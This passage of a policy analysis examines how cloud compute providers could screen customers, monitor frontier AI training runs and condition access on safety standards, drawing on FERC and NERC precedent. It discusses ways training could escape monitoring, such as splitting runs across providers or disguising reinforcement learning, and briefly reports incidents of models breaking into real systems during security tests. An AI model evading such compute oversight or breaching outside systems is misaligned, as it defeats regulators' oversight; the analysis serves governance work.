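Adding the missing words to the bill would help providers screen out unlawful uses. The word "reasonable" is riskier, because a provider might decide that a competitor's huge training run was an unreasonable use of scarce chips.

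Other parts of the bill are more useful, such as the duty to publish refusal policies, though providers would not have to explain individual refusals. Providers also could not use private information about customers' cloud use to guide their other businesses. It is unclear whether this ban covers documents about a customer's owners and investors, which a competitor might find just as valuable.

The bill also bars companies controlled by a foreign adversary from suing for damages. A startup that sued over a refusal would therefore probably have to reveal its owners in court.

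### Two applicants for the same 10,000 chips

Suppose a startup registered in Delaware asks for 10,000 chips for three months at the published price. An investment fund owns 40 percent of the startup's shares. The startup will not name the people behind the fund because the fund does not want the provider to know which AI companies it backs. Two days later, the provider's own AI affiliate asks for the same chips. The provider refuses the startup and serves the affiliate.

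The refusal may be proper. The planned run would exceed the GPT-4 threshold, so Egan and Heim's scheme would require the startup to disclose its owners. The affiliate passes this part of the check automatically because the provider owns it. But it should still have to state its purpose, accept monitoring and appear in the same records as any other customer.

A regulator would need to compare this refusal with how the provider treated earlier applicants. Suppose that in the past year, 12 applicants initially withheld their owners' names. If the provider immediately refused three that competed with its models but gave the other nine two more weeks, it would be using a legitimate rule to discriminate. If it gave all 12 the extra two weeks and refused only the three that still would not answer, it would have treated them fairly.

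The startup should get the same two weeks without losing its place. Leaving the chips idle for that long would cost the provider $6.7 million in rent, so it could let another customer use them in the meantime, as long as that customer leaves if the startup qualifies. The temporary customer could be the provider's own affiliate, paying the published price.

An independent verifier could address the startup's worry about confidentiality. The startup would give its owners' names to the verifier, which would tell the provider only whether the startup had passed. Allison and Triolo suggest a similar arrangement to reassure foreign governments, in which developers would report to their own governments and cloud companies would only confirm that they had done so. If the startup won't tell even an independent verifier who owns it, the provider should refuse to serve it, even though the refusal benefits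 the provider's affiliate.

### What a compatible rule needs

Providers should publish a list of the documents they require from customers and the grounds on which they may refuse a customer, after a regulator has approved both. They should withhold details of how they detect fraud, because publishing these would help people evade the checks. The regulator could review those methods in private.

A customer that fails screening should get a written reason within a few days. If the explanation would warn a suspect or reveal an investigation, the provider could give it to the regulator instead. The regulator could count these confidential refusals to see whether an unusual share went to the provider's competitors.

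Appeals have to be quick because a delay of a few months could ruin a startup. FERC's tariff lets service begin while the two sides argue over terms. This works for disputes about price but would work poorly for disputes about safety or identity, because the customer could finish a three-month training run before anyone decided whether it should have started. The provider should instead keep the customer's place in the queue while an independent reviewer decides, preferably within two weeks.

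Providers also need some protection from lawsuits. If the triple damages for a wrongful refusal were much larger than the penalty for serving the wrong customer, a provider would have a reason to serve customers it had doubts about.

Protection for good-faith refusals can also be too broad. A 1996 US law protects online services that block material they consider objectionable. The security company Malwarebytes relied on it after its software flagged a competitor's program as a threat. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the law did not protect blocking a competitor's product in order to harm it. A compute law could avoid some of this litigation by protecting a provider only if it applied a published criterion, gave its reason and held its affiliates to the same standard. If the chips a refused customer wanted went to an affiliate, the provider should have to prove that it met these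 conditions. A protected provider should still have to serve the customer if the reviewer found the refusal mistaken.

### The cost to small providers

Egan and Heim expect their scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a few customers of large, well-funded companies. But much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a compliance programme costs $2 million a year, a provider that rents out 200,000 chips all year pays about a tenth of a cent per chip-hour. A provider that rents out 2,000 chips pays 11 cents, nearly 6 percent of a price of $2 per chip-hour.

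A high threshold spares small providers most of this. One customer using all 2,000 chips continuously would take about 290 days to reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The small provider could therefore just record how much each customer used and refer the rare customer approaching the threshold to the independent verifier.

The 2024 proposal would have been harder on small providers because it had no minimum account size. BIS planned to take a provider's size into account and to exempt those with good security programmes, but a large company with a compliance department could have applied for an exemption more easily.

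If small providers were completely exempt from screening, a developer could evade it by renting 1,000 chips from each of ten companies, although slow connections between the sites would make it difficult to train one large model on them. The November 2026 rule already affects some small companies. A foreign data centre with 1,000 H100s may now have to find out who ultimately owns its customers before a supplier will sell it more chips.

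## Would open access help or hinder the monitoring of frontier training?

Identity checks establish who rented the chips, and monitoring means finding out what the customer does with them. A cloud provider can learn a fair amount about that use without reading the customer's code or data.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers help secure models against theft, record who uses how much compute, verify that customers' activity matches their reports, and cut off customers who break the rules. Monitoring depends mainly on record keeping and verification. Providers already have most of the data they would need to store, but to verify reports they would have to actively check claims, such as a customer's statement that it is training several small models rather than one large one.

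| Record | Examples | What it helps to establish | How easily a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, IP address | Who the customer is | Fairly easily |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Type of work and compute actually used | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
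| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Type of work and compute actually used | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code and training data | The customer's own files | What the model is and how the developer built it | Providers do not normally look |

Six providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 said they often already collected cluster and machine data to run their services better.

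These data can help distinguish training from other work. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Software can learn to recognise such patterns, and on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy.

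That result may not hold in a commercial data centre, because researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs. Even with a 5 percent error rate, the software would correctly flag about 10 jobs and wrongly flag about 50. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, and following up when the software's result contradicts the declaration or is inconclusive.

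Some newer chips have a sealed area that could let a customer prove a specific fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this approach in commercial use.

### One run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and trains a model at 40 percent of that speed:

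*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second*

*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days*

The run reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on day 3 and the California and New York threshold of 10²⁶ on day 29. By then, the developer has spent about $139 million, at $2 per chip-hour.

The provider's billing records would show who rented the chips, what type they were, how many there were and for how long. They would also set an upper limit, because 100,000 chips running at full speed for 29 days could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. But billing records alone would leave several questions open:

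- Did the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, or at 10 percent?
- Was the customer training a model or answering users' questions?
- Did the chips train one large model or ten smaller ones?
- Did the developer start from a model that it had partly trained elsewhere?
- What data did it use, and what can the model do?

Power and network data could show how busy the chips were, whether they were probably training a model, and whether they were working together or in separate groups, but not what the model had learned.

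Billing records are more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving one. The startup that rents 10,000 chips for 90 days could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator with a threshold of 10²⁶ could ignore it unless it was also using compute elsewhere. However, many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, which would raise the startup's limit to 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the rule would have to specify which speed to use.

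### What developers already report

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate models below the threshold as well. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also document how much compute they used and give regulators that information on request.

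California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months. All developers above the compute threshold must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. But *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, does not require anyone to announce the start of a training run or disclose how much compute it used.

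New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. Large privately held developers must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. The alert mentions no duty to report the start of a training run, but a new state office can write further reporting rules.

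The US government has chosen a test of ability instead of a compute threshold. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs three agencies, including the National Security Agency, to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model 30 days before release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

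Officials finalised the framework's details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Just Security points out that the order does not create a compulsory licence, and that the government would need a statutory basis to impose one. The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

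Suppose the developer in the example releases its model 180 days after training begins. The table shows when each government would learn about it.

| Scheme | What triggers it | What the government learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | That the model has crossed the threshold, or will | By day 17 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Risks from internal use; risk assessments at release | Possibly in a quarterly summary; otherwise day 180 |
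| US framework | Score on a classified hacking test | What the model can do | Day 150, if the developer cooperates |
| Provider reports, if a law required them | A large enough reservation | Who has booked how many chips, and for how long | Before day 1 |

### What provider records would add

Developers supply nearly all of this information. SB 53 forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can punish only the false statements it discovers. Regulators could check what developers report against a compute provider's records.

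Tax collection offers some evidence that people report more accurately when someone else reports the same information. The US tax authority estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of wages, which their employers also report, but about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so the second report does not explain the whole difference. Compute is also harder to count than wages, but a developer would still be less likely to understate its training compute if it knew that the provider had reported the number of chips.

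Provider records would also reveal developers that regulators had not heard of. A new company could raise enough money for a $139 million training run while having almost no revenue. It would fall below the $500 million revenue test, so it would not have to publish a risk plan or send quarterly summaries, but its cloud provider would know about the run from the day they signed the contract.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most information to themselves and share it only when they suspect a violation or the law requires it. This protects trade secrets but gives up much of the early warning. A law could instead require providers to send a short automatic notice of any reservation large enough to cross the training compute threshold, and let them keep the detailed data unless a regulator had a reason to ask for it.

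### Turning in-house training into a sale

When Google trains Gemini on its own chips, it has no outside customer to bill. Under structural separation, Google's AI business would have to rent chips from an independent cloud company, and the two would sign a contract and keep separate accounts. A regulator could then compare what the cloud company sold with what the AI company reported using.

Heim and colleagues worry that a provider and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, if necessary, limits on the partnerships, including through antitrust law. Concerns about dangerous AI and about monopoly support much the same policies here.

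Separation would weaken the incentive to collude but not remove it. An independent cloud company might depend even more on one developer than Microsoft does on OpenAI, and it would not want to lose that customer by reporting it too readily.

Functional unbundling would create many of the same records at less cost, but the same managers would control both sets of accounts. A regulator would therefore need to inspect the provider's power and scheduling data as well as its record of internal payments.

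Neither remedy would cover a company that trains only on its own chips. Separation might even create another such company, if a newly independent AI company decided to build its own data centres.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI handled this problem better. It required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough internal connections, whether or not they rented it out. The 100,000 chips in the example have exactly that peak speed. The requirement ended with the order in January 2025. A new compute law could restore it with a lower threshold, since Heim and colleagues note that smaller clusters can also train frontier models.

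### What public posting would reveal

Order 889 made utilities post their spare transmission capacity online. If cloud providers had to post their spare chips in the same way, and one provider's total fell from 100,000 to zero overnight, anyone looking at the postings could tell that somebody had made a very large booking. Journalists and researchers, as well as regulators, could then look into it.

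A list of spare chips would miss the most important clusters, because providers often build them for one customer and never offer them to anyone else. Microsoft's supercomputer for OpenAI would never have appeared on such a list. Providers should therefore post the total size of each large cluster and how much of it customers have reserved.

Publishing customers' names as well might encourage the kind of racing that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled. The regulator could see the names immediately while the public saw only totals, perhaps some months later. The delay would make the totals less useful to a startup looking for chips, so current spare capacity would have to stay public.

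An access rule could also make records easier to compare. FERC's tariff set common definitions of capacity, service and reservations for utilities. Cloud providers each have their own products and accounting methods. Heim and colleagues want standard reports so that regulators can add up a developer's use across several providers.

### When customers use several clouds

A more successful access rule would scatter these records more widely. Ramzanali describes how a life science company might benefit from easier switching. It could keep its main systems on Amazon's cloud, analyse its business on Microsoft's, train genetic models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips, and offer the finished models through Google. Each provider would then know only part of what the company was doing, and CoreWeave might never learn who used the models trained on its chips.

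A large run could also go unreported if a developer switches providers without intending to hide it. Suppose the developer of the 10²⁶ model finds a lower price and moves its work to a second provider halfway through. Each provider sees only 5 × 10²⁵ operations and has nothing to report.

A regulator could solve this by pooling the records. Providers could report every customer that used more than 10²⁵ operations in a year, and the regulator could add up the totals for companies with the same owners. At 40 percent of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, a customer would have to spend about $14 million to reach that threshold, so most customers would never be reported. Reporting to a regulator also avoids the antitrust problem of competitors sharing customer information directly. Heim and colleagues propose that providers also report how fast a customer is computing, because a high speed can reveal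 part of a large run before the total crosses any threshold.

One switching rule, the Vanderbilt bill's ban on charges for moving data out, might accidentally remove some useful evidence. Providers measure the data that enters and leaves their clusters, partly because they charge for some of it. Heim and colleagues note that these measurements can show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same training run. Without those charges, providers would probably still measure the traffic to manage their networks, but they might keep less detailed records. A monitoring law could require them to keep the measurements.

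A developer can also switch to a provider in another country, and new customers may avoid countries with strict oversight. Heim and colleagues give an example of why foreign customers might be distrustful. In 2022, the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which could then share some information with the United States. Such arrangements would be slow to negotiate and would help little with customers from countries that do not want to cooperate.

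### Limits on using customers' data

The Vanderbilt bill would stop a provider from using non-public information about customers' cloud use to "inform business decisions", except to run or improve its cloud. The ban has no explicit exception for safety.

Suppose a provider's software detects signs that a customer who claimed to be running a chatbot is training a very large model. The provider can safely report this if a law requires it to, because the bill does not limit the application of other laws. If no law requires a report, the provider has to decide whether investigating the customer counts as running its cloud. It probably does, at least when the customer has broken the terms of service. But the customer could sue for three times its losses, so a cautious provider might choose not to investigate.

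An exception for monitoring would be easy to write. It would let a provider use data about chips, power and network traffic to estimate compute, check customers' declarations and report to a regulator, but not share the data with its own AI researchers, sales staff or investment team. Monitoring staff would have to work separately from those teams, as under Order 889.

With that exception, the ban would help oversight. A developer has good reason to resist monitoring by a competitor, but may accept more monitoring if the law prevents the competitor from profiting from it.

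### The reporting rule that the Vanderbilt bill would delete

The Vanderbilt bill would order the Commerce Department to finish its 2024 rule on foreign cloud customers within 90 days, while leaving out the rule's reports on customers who train large AI models. The government would then know more about who the foreign customers were, but no more about what they were training.

Ramzanali gives the reasons briefly, citing comments from two research and advocacy groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for Democracy and Technology. He summarises them as arguing that the reporting requirement did not reflect proven risks and would be hard to administer. Some commenters also questioned the legal authority for both presidential orders behind the rule.

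The argument that the risks are unproven was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Those incidents show that advanced models can do real damage, but not that measuring training compute is the best way to identify such models.

A more serious objection is administrative. Providers do not read their customers' code, so they cannot be sure what a customer is training. But a rule could require providers to report large reservations, which they could do with little more than billing data, and leave the regulator to find out what the reservations were for.

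Congress can grant the legal authority itself, so doubts about that authority are a poor reason for it to delete the provision. Ramzanali says the bill would grant the authority for identity checks.

The deletion would matter less for the leading American developers, since the 2024 rule covered only foreign customers. Biden's order separately required American developers to report their own large training runs, but that requirement is gone too. Restoring the deleted provision alone would therefore leave most frontier training unreported. A better provision would cover both domestic and foreign customers.

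### How well compute still tracks capability

All these records measure compute, which is useful only if compute helps predict what a model can do. It has become a less reliable predictor as developers have put more compute into later stages of training and into running finished models.

One of these later stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which resembles answering users' questions. A provider looking for the steady pattern of a 2024 training run might mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary use. Heim and colleagues expected such patterns to change and warned that providers would have to keep updating their methods.

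California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later changes towards its threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ brings the model under the law. If the 100,000 chips run at only 20 percent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, that stage takes 29 days, compared with 17 days for the initial training. A provider that classified the second stage as ordinary use would report only 6 × 10²⁵ operations and fail to identify the model as covered.

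A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, and training thresholds do not count this compute. Provider records could still show how many chips a company was using to run its models, and the number of chips limits how many copies it can run and how fast they work. If a model can hack computer systems, the difference between running ten copies and a million may matter more than the difference between training it with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and 1.1 × 10²⁶.

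Training methods also become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. The same 100,000 chips could train it in about a week, and it would fall well below California's threshold. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger therefore has to fall as training needs less compute, even though one meant to identify the leading developers has to rise as they use more.

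Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which companies to examine, because the leading developers continue to buy enormous amounts of it, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. The federal government's hacking test should be a better measure for one kind of danger, but it requires a model to test, and by the time officials have one, the developer may have been using it internally for months. Officials could use large compute reservations to decide when to start asking for access.

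From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, including the threshold. Among other things, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. If the threshold is based on compute and the developer rents its chips, cloud providers' records are the most obvious way to verify this.

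## Could access be made conditional on safety and security standards?

Order 888 made utilities carry their competitors' power. Since 2007, the companies that own or run power plants and high-voltage lines, including those competitors, have also had to follow binding reliability standards. Those standards offer a model for making access to compute conditional on safety and security.

### From voluntary rules to section 215

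Utilities founded NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, in 1968, three years after a blackout cut off power to some 30 million people. NERC wrote rules for running the grid safely but could not enforce them. It relied on utilities to cooperate, and open access later turned many of them into competitors.

On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how many lines they were losing. The outages spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint investigation by the two governments found several violations of NERC's rules, but NERC had no power to fine anyone. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory.

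Congress did this for the electric grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC certifies an organisation to write the standards, and in 2006 it chose NERC. A team of experts drafts each standard, the industry votes on it, and NERC's board adopts it. FERC then approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a particular problem by a deadline, but it cannot write the standard itself. Once FERC approves a standard, either FERC or NERC can enforce it (Federal Register, 2026).

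Section 215 covers "all users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage grid (statute quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins, 2026). It therefore applies to the city-owned and cooperative utilities that FERC could not order to file open access tariffs in 1996. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007.

### Audits, penalties and cybersecurity

Six regional bodies check compliance on NERC's behalf. They audit the companies that run the main control centres about every three years, and most others less often. Between audits, companies must keep evidence of compliance, and they report many of their own violations. The maximum penalty was originally $1 million a day, the same as FERC could impose for breaking the tariff, and has since risen with inflation.

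NERC's cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, sort computer systems by how much damage their failure could do to the grid. For the more important systems, companies must check employees' backgrounds, control remote access and look for new security patches at least every 35 days.

In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of these standards, or about $79,000 per violation. NERC withheld the company's name, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy, which had yearly revenue above $20 billion. The penalty is unlikely to have deterred a company of that size.

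The standards also have gaps. NERC's own review in January 2026 concluded that most of the technology used to run power plants and transmission falls outside the two stricter CIP categories, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a think tank that wants security rules for data centres.

### When a common standard is not discrimination

Requiring every power plant of a certain size to stay connected through a brief drop in voltage is not undue discrimination, because the utility's own plants face the same test as a competitor's. A competitor that fails can fix its equipment and try again.

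However, a standard can apply to everyone and still be unfair. For example, requiring ten years' experience of running power plants would shut out only newcomers. Under Section 215, FERC may approve a standard only if it is not unduly discriminatory or preferential. FERC must give weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC about a standard's effect on competition. A compute law should include the same limit on deference, because the people who know enough to write AI standards mostly work for companies that would benefit from having fewer competitors.

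Standards can also be stricter for some users than for others. The CIP standards are stricter for a control centre that serves millions of people than for a small power plant, because its failure would do more harm. A compute standard could likewise apply only above a training compute threshold.

### What a developer would have to show

For compute, the counterpart of NERC could be a body in which cloud providers, developers, their customers and independent researchers all had votes, and no group could pass or block a standard alone. A federal agency would approve its standards. The agency would need FERC's power to demand a standard by a certain date. It would also need a power FERC lacks, to issue a temporary standard if the industry missed the deadline. NERC set up a task force on data centres and other large electricity users in August 2024, but IFP expects no enforceable duties on these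 users before 2028. AI developers will have released and replaced several generations of models by then.

Consider again the developer that rents 100,000 chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The run lasts 29 days, so an audit every three years would probably miss it. The developer would have to satisfy an accredited auditor before the chips start:

- It can protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
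- It will keep the model away from outside computer systems during training and testing.
- It has decided which dangerous abilities to test for, when to test, and which results would make it stop.
- Someone with the authority to halt the run is available at any hour.

Like the independent verifier of a customer's owners, the auditor would certify to the provider only that the developer had passed, without sharing the developer's security plans or test results. The provider's own AI affiliate would need the same certification.

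NERC can specify how many seconds a plant must withstand a given drop in voltage, but nobody can yet say as precisely when a model is safe to train. The first standards should therefore focus on theft protection, isolation and emergency stops, which auditors can check with methods they already use for other computer systems.

A breach should have consequences that the developer knows in advance. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, recently proposed such terms for data centres that connect sooner by agreeing to cut their power use on request. The data centres would have five minutes to respond. According to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), one failure would bring a 120-day suspension and a second would end the service.

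Those penalties are too blunt for compute. A 120-day suspension would last four times as long as the developer's whole run and, at $2 per chip-hour, would take away $576 million worth of chip time. A developer with a missing document might instead get a few days' notice. If it failed a security test, its run could be paused at the last saved copy until it fixed the problem. Even a one-week pause would cost the developer about $34 million if it had to keep paying for the chips, which would give it a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

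The provider could stop the run immediately if the model was breaking into other systems, but it would have to tell the regulator the same day. Its affiliate could not use the idle chips, because the provider could otherwise profit from declaring an emergency.

### An access condition or a licence for developers

A nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a connection to the grid. The grid operator checks how the plant will affect the lines, but it does not decide whether the reactor is safe. A compute law could divide the work in the same way. A public body would license developers, and cloud providers would check that developers have a licence.

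| | Condition in the access terms | Licence for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that rent chips | All developers above a threshold, including those with their own chips |
| When someone checks | Before each large rental | Before the developer begins, and at renewal |
| Who stops a violator | The provider, by pausing the chips | The regulator, by ordering the developer to stop |
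| What it can cover | Mainly security and conduct during training | Also how the developer uses and sells the finished model |
| Main weakness | Misses in-house training | One slow or mistaken decision can keep a company out of the industry |

An access condition would be easier to enforce against developers that rent chips, because the provider controls them. A developer with its own data centre might ignore an order while it fought in court. But conditions that applied only to rentals would put developers without their own chips at a disadvantage. Google could train Gemini without a certificate while a startup that rented from Google needed one, so the rule would favour the provider even though it treated all customers equally.

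The safety duty should therefore apply to every developer that plans a run above the threshold, whoever owns the chips. Providers could enforce it for rented compute, and the regulator would have to inspect in-house runs itself. The regulator could require a certificate for each run instead of a full licence. This would give it less power over who may enter the industry, but also less say over what happens to the model after training.

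### What FERC has ordered for data centres

Data centres need grid connections as well as chips, and FERC has recently begun to rewrite the terms for those connections.

Some developers want to build beside a power plant and take electricity from it directly. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear rules for such arrangements. It told PJM to offer four kinds of service:

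- ordinary network service;
- a temporary version that PJM can interrupt until it has finished the necessary grid upgrades;
- firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts;
- non-firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts.

A 500-megawatt data centre beside a 400-megawatt plant, for example, might need only 100 megawatts of firm service from the grid. FERC settled some of the rates and terms in June 2026, in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), and asked for further changes.

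The same day, FERC ordered PJM and the five other regional grid operators it regulates to defend their rules for large electricity users or change them. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the version for PJM, suggests that studies of a new large user should take no more than 60 to 90 days. It also lists operating conditions that PJM's tariff may need. Data centres might have to supply hourly forecasts and live data, stay connected through brief disturbances, and let PJM disconnect them remotely in an emergency. These resemble the conditions a compute law might impose, since each would apply for as long as the customer took the service.

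The orders did not go as far as the Energy Department wanted. In October 2025, the department had asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over connecting large users to the interstate grid, according to the law firm White & Case. Latitude Media reports that FERC declined to claim that wider authority or to require faster connections for data centres that can reduce their demand. The orders also do not cover regions without a regional grid operator, such as most of the Southeast, although Steptoe's *Accelerating grid access for large loads* notes that FERC's chairman left open the possibility of a later rule.

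FERC has also refused to give PJM some powers that it might have used as leverage over large users. FERC denied a request from PJM's market monitor to establish that PJM could turn large users away, according to RTO Insider's *FERC denies IMM complaint establish PJM authority reject large loads*. In October 2026, it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power first to large users that had not brought matching new generation. FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

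All six operators proposed new rules between November 13 and 19, 2026. PJM would study new power plants and large users together in one year instead of two (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). The Midwestern operator would charge a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee to discourage speculative requests. Writing for an association of corporate electricity buyers, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's plan would slow connections down.

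FERC normally has 60 days to act on such proposals, so most decisions are due around mid-January 2027. For now, data centres have a collection of regional plans, and Allsup (2026) describes the landscape as "more fractured than ever" in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*.

### Faster connection in exchange for security

In June, IFP wanted FERC to offer faster connections to data centres that could cut their demand on request, provided they also secured the computer systems that affect the grid.

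IFP explains that a large factory such as an aluminium smelter changes its power use gradually, whereas tens of thousands of chips can start or stop in a fraction of a second. Engineers training large models have run dummy calculations to keep power demand steady. An attacker who took over a data centre's controls could switch the centre's load on and off until the grid became unstable.

A version of this problem has already occurred by accident. On July 22, 2026, data centres using nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched to their own generators after a routine grid disturbance, the largest such event in PJM's history, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). PJM managed it safely, but the event shows how quickly many sites can act together, even without an attack.

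Under the proposal, a data centre in the fast lane would have to separate its grid controls from its office network and AI systems, restrict remote access, install security patches and report relevant attacks to the grid operator. An outside auditor would check these measures before the site received power and periodically afterwards. Meanwhile, FERC would tell NERC to write permanent cybersecurity standards for all large data centres.

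FERC has adopted part of the second step. In July 2026, its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* ordered NERC to file its first data centre standards by December 31, but the order does not mention cyber or physical security. NERC's draft criteria would cover sites that connect at 60 kilovolts or more with at least 20 megawatts of demand, including at least 1 megawatt of computing. Epoch AI's figures imply that the developer's 100,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts if each were equivalent to an H100, so the data centre housing them would easily qualify. The duties would fall on the data centre, but not on a developer that only rented chips there.

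FERC's authority to impose the fast-lane condition is uncertain. The agency claims exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission, but accepts that states regulate retail sales of electricity. A data centre usually buys its power from a utility, and the utility is the transmission customer. FERC could put security terms in the utility's transmission agreement, similar to the remote disconnection term it has suggested. A direct agreement with the data centre would depend more on the wider authority FERC has not claimed. Section 215 offers a stronger legal basis because it covers "users" of the grid and its definition of reliability standards includes cybersecurity, although FERC has little experience applying it to electricity customers.

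The ban on undue preference also limits what FERC could ask for. Suppose two 300-megawatt data centres both promise to cut their demand within five minutes. One has secured its controls, while an attacker could easily take over the other's. The grid operator has a good reason to connect the secured data centre sooner, because it can rely on that data centre to cut its demand as promised.

Now suppose both data centres have secure controls but only one protects its AI models from theft. They pose the same risk to the grid, so connecting one sooner would be hard to defend. A condition about dangerous AI abilities would be even harder to defend, and section 215 does not let NERC set general safety standards even for electrical equipment. Conditions on grid access can therefore make data centres safer for the grid, but Congress would have to pass a new law before FERC could use them to make AI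 models safer.

Even within those limits, IFP's proposal has a gap. A data centre that waited for an ordinary connection could pose the same danger as one in the fast lane, yet it would escape the security conditions until NERC's standards arrived. IFP could reply that fast-lane sites depend more on remote controls, but that would justify stricter rules for those sites, not an exemption for the others.

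### Two missions, interested authors and fading leverage

A regulator that must connect data centres quickly may be reluctant to delay them for security. When FERC announced its June orders, it stressed speed and "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" alongside protection for consumers. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974, Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A compute law could likewise let one agency enforce access and another approve safety standards, with a deadline for settling disagreements so that developers are not left waiting indefinitely.

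Industry bodies also have reasons to postpone expensive rules. According to IFP, NERC's drafting team left cyber and physical security out of its first round of data centre standards, and put off even the requirement to stay connected during voltage drops. The team may simply have been short of time, but the rules are delayed either way. AI companies might instead favour expensive rules if the burden fell mainly on newcomers. A $5 million compliance programme would add nearly 4 percent to the cost of one $139 million training run, but less than half a percent for a developer that spread it over ten such runs. Giving small developers seats on the standards body would help, as would a regulator that made its own judgement about competition.

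Grid operators have the most leverage before a site opens, when each month of waiting is expensive. FERC told PJM not to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, so many data centres will keep their current terms. PJM's temporary service also lasts only until the grid upgrades are complete, after which the customer has ordinary firm service and less to lose. An operator would hesitate to disconnect a huge site over an outdated security patch, and the site may have its own generators. Strict conditions could also lead developers to build off the grid or abroad, which IFP already considers a drawback of slow connections.

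Conditions can be imposed more often on access to chips than on grid connection, because a developer that rents chips must come back for each new cluster. NERC's standards would apply for longer than a condition on the initial connection, since a registered data centre would have to comply for as long as it used the grid.
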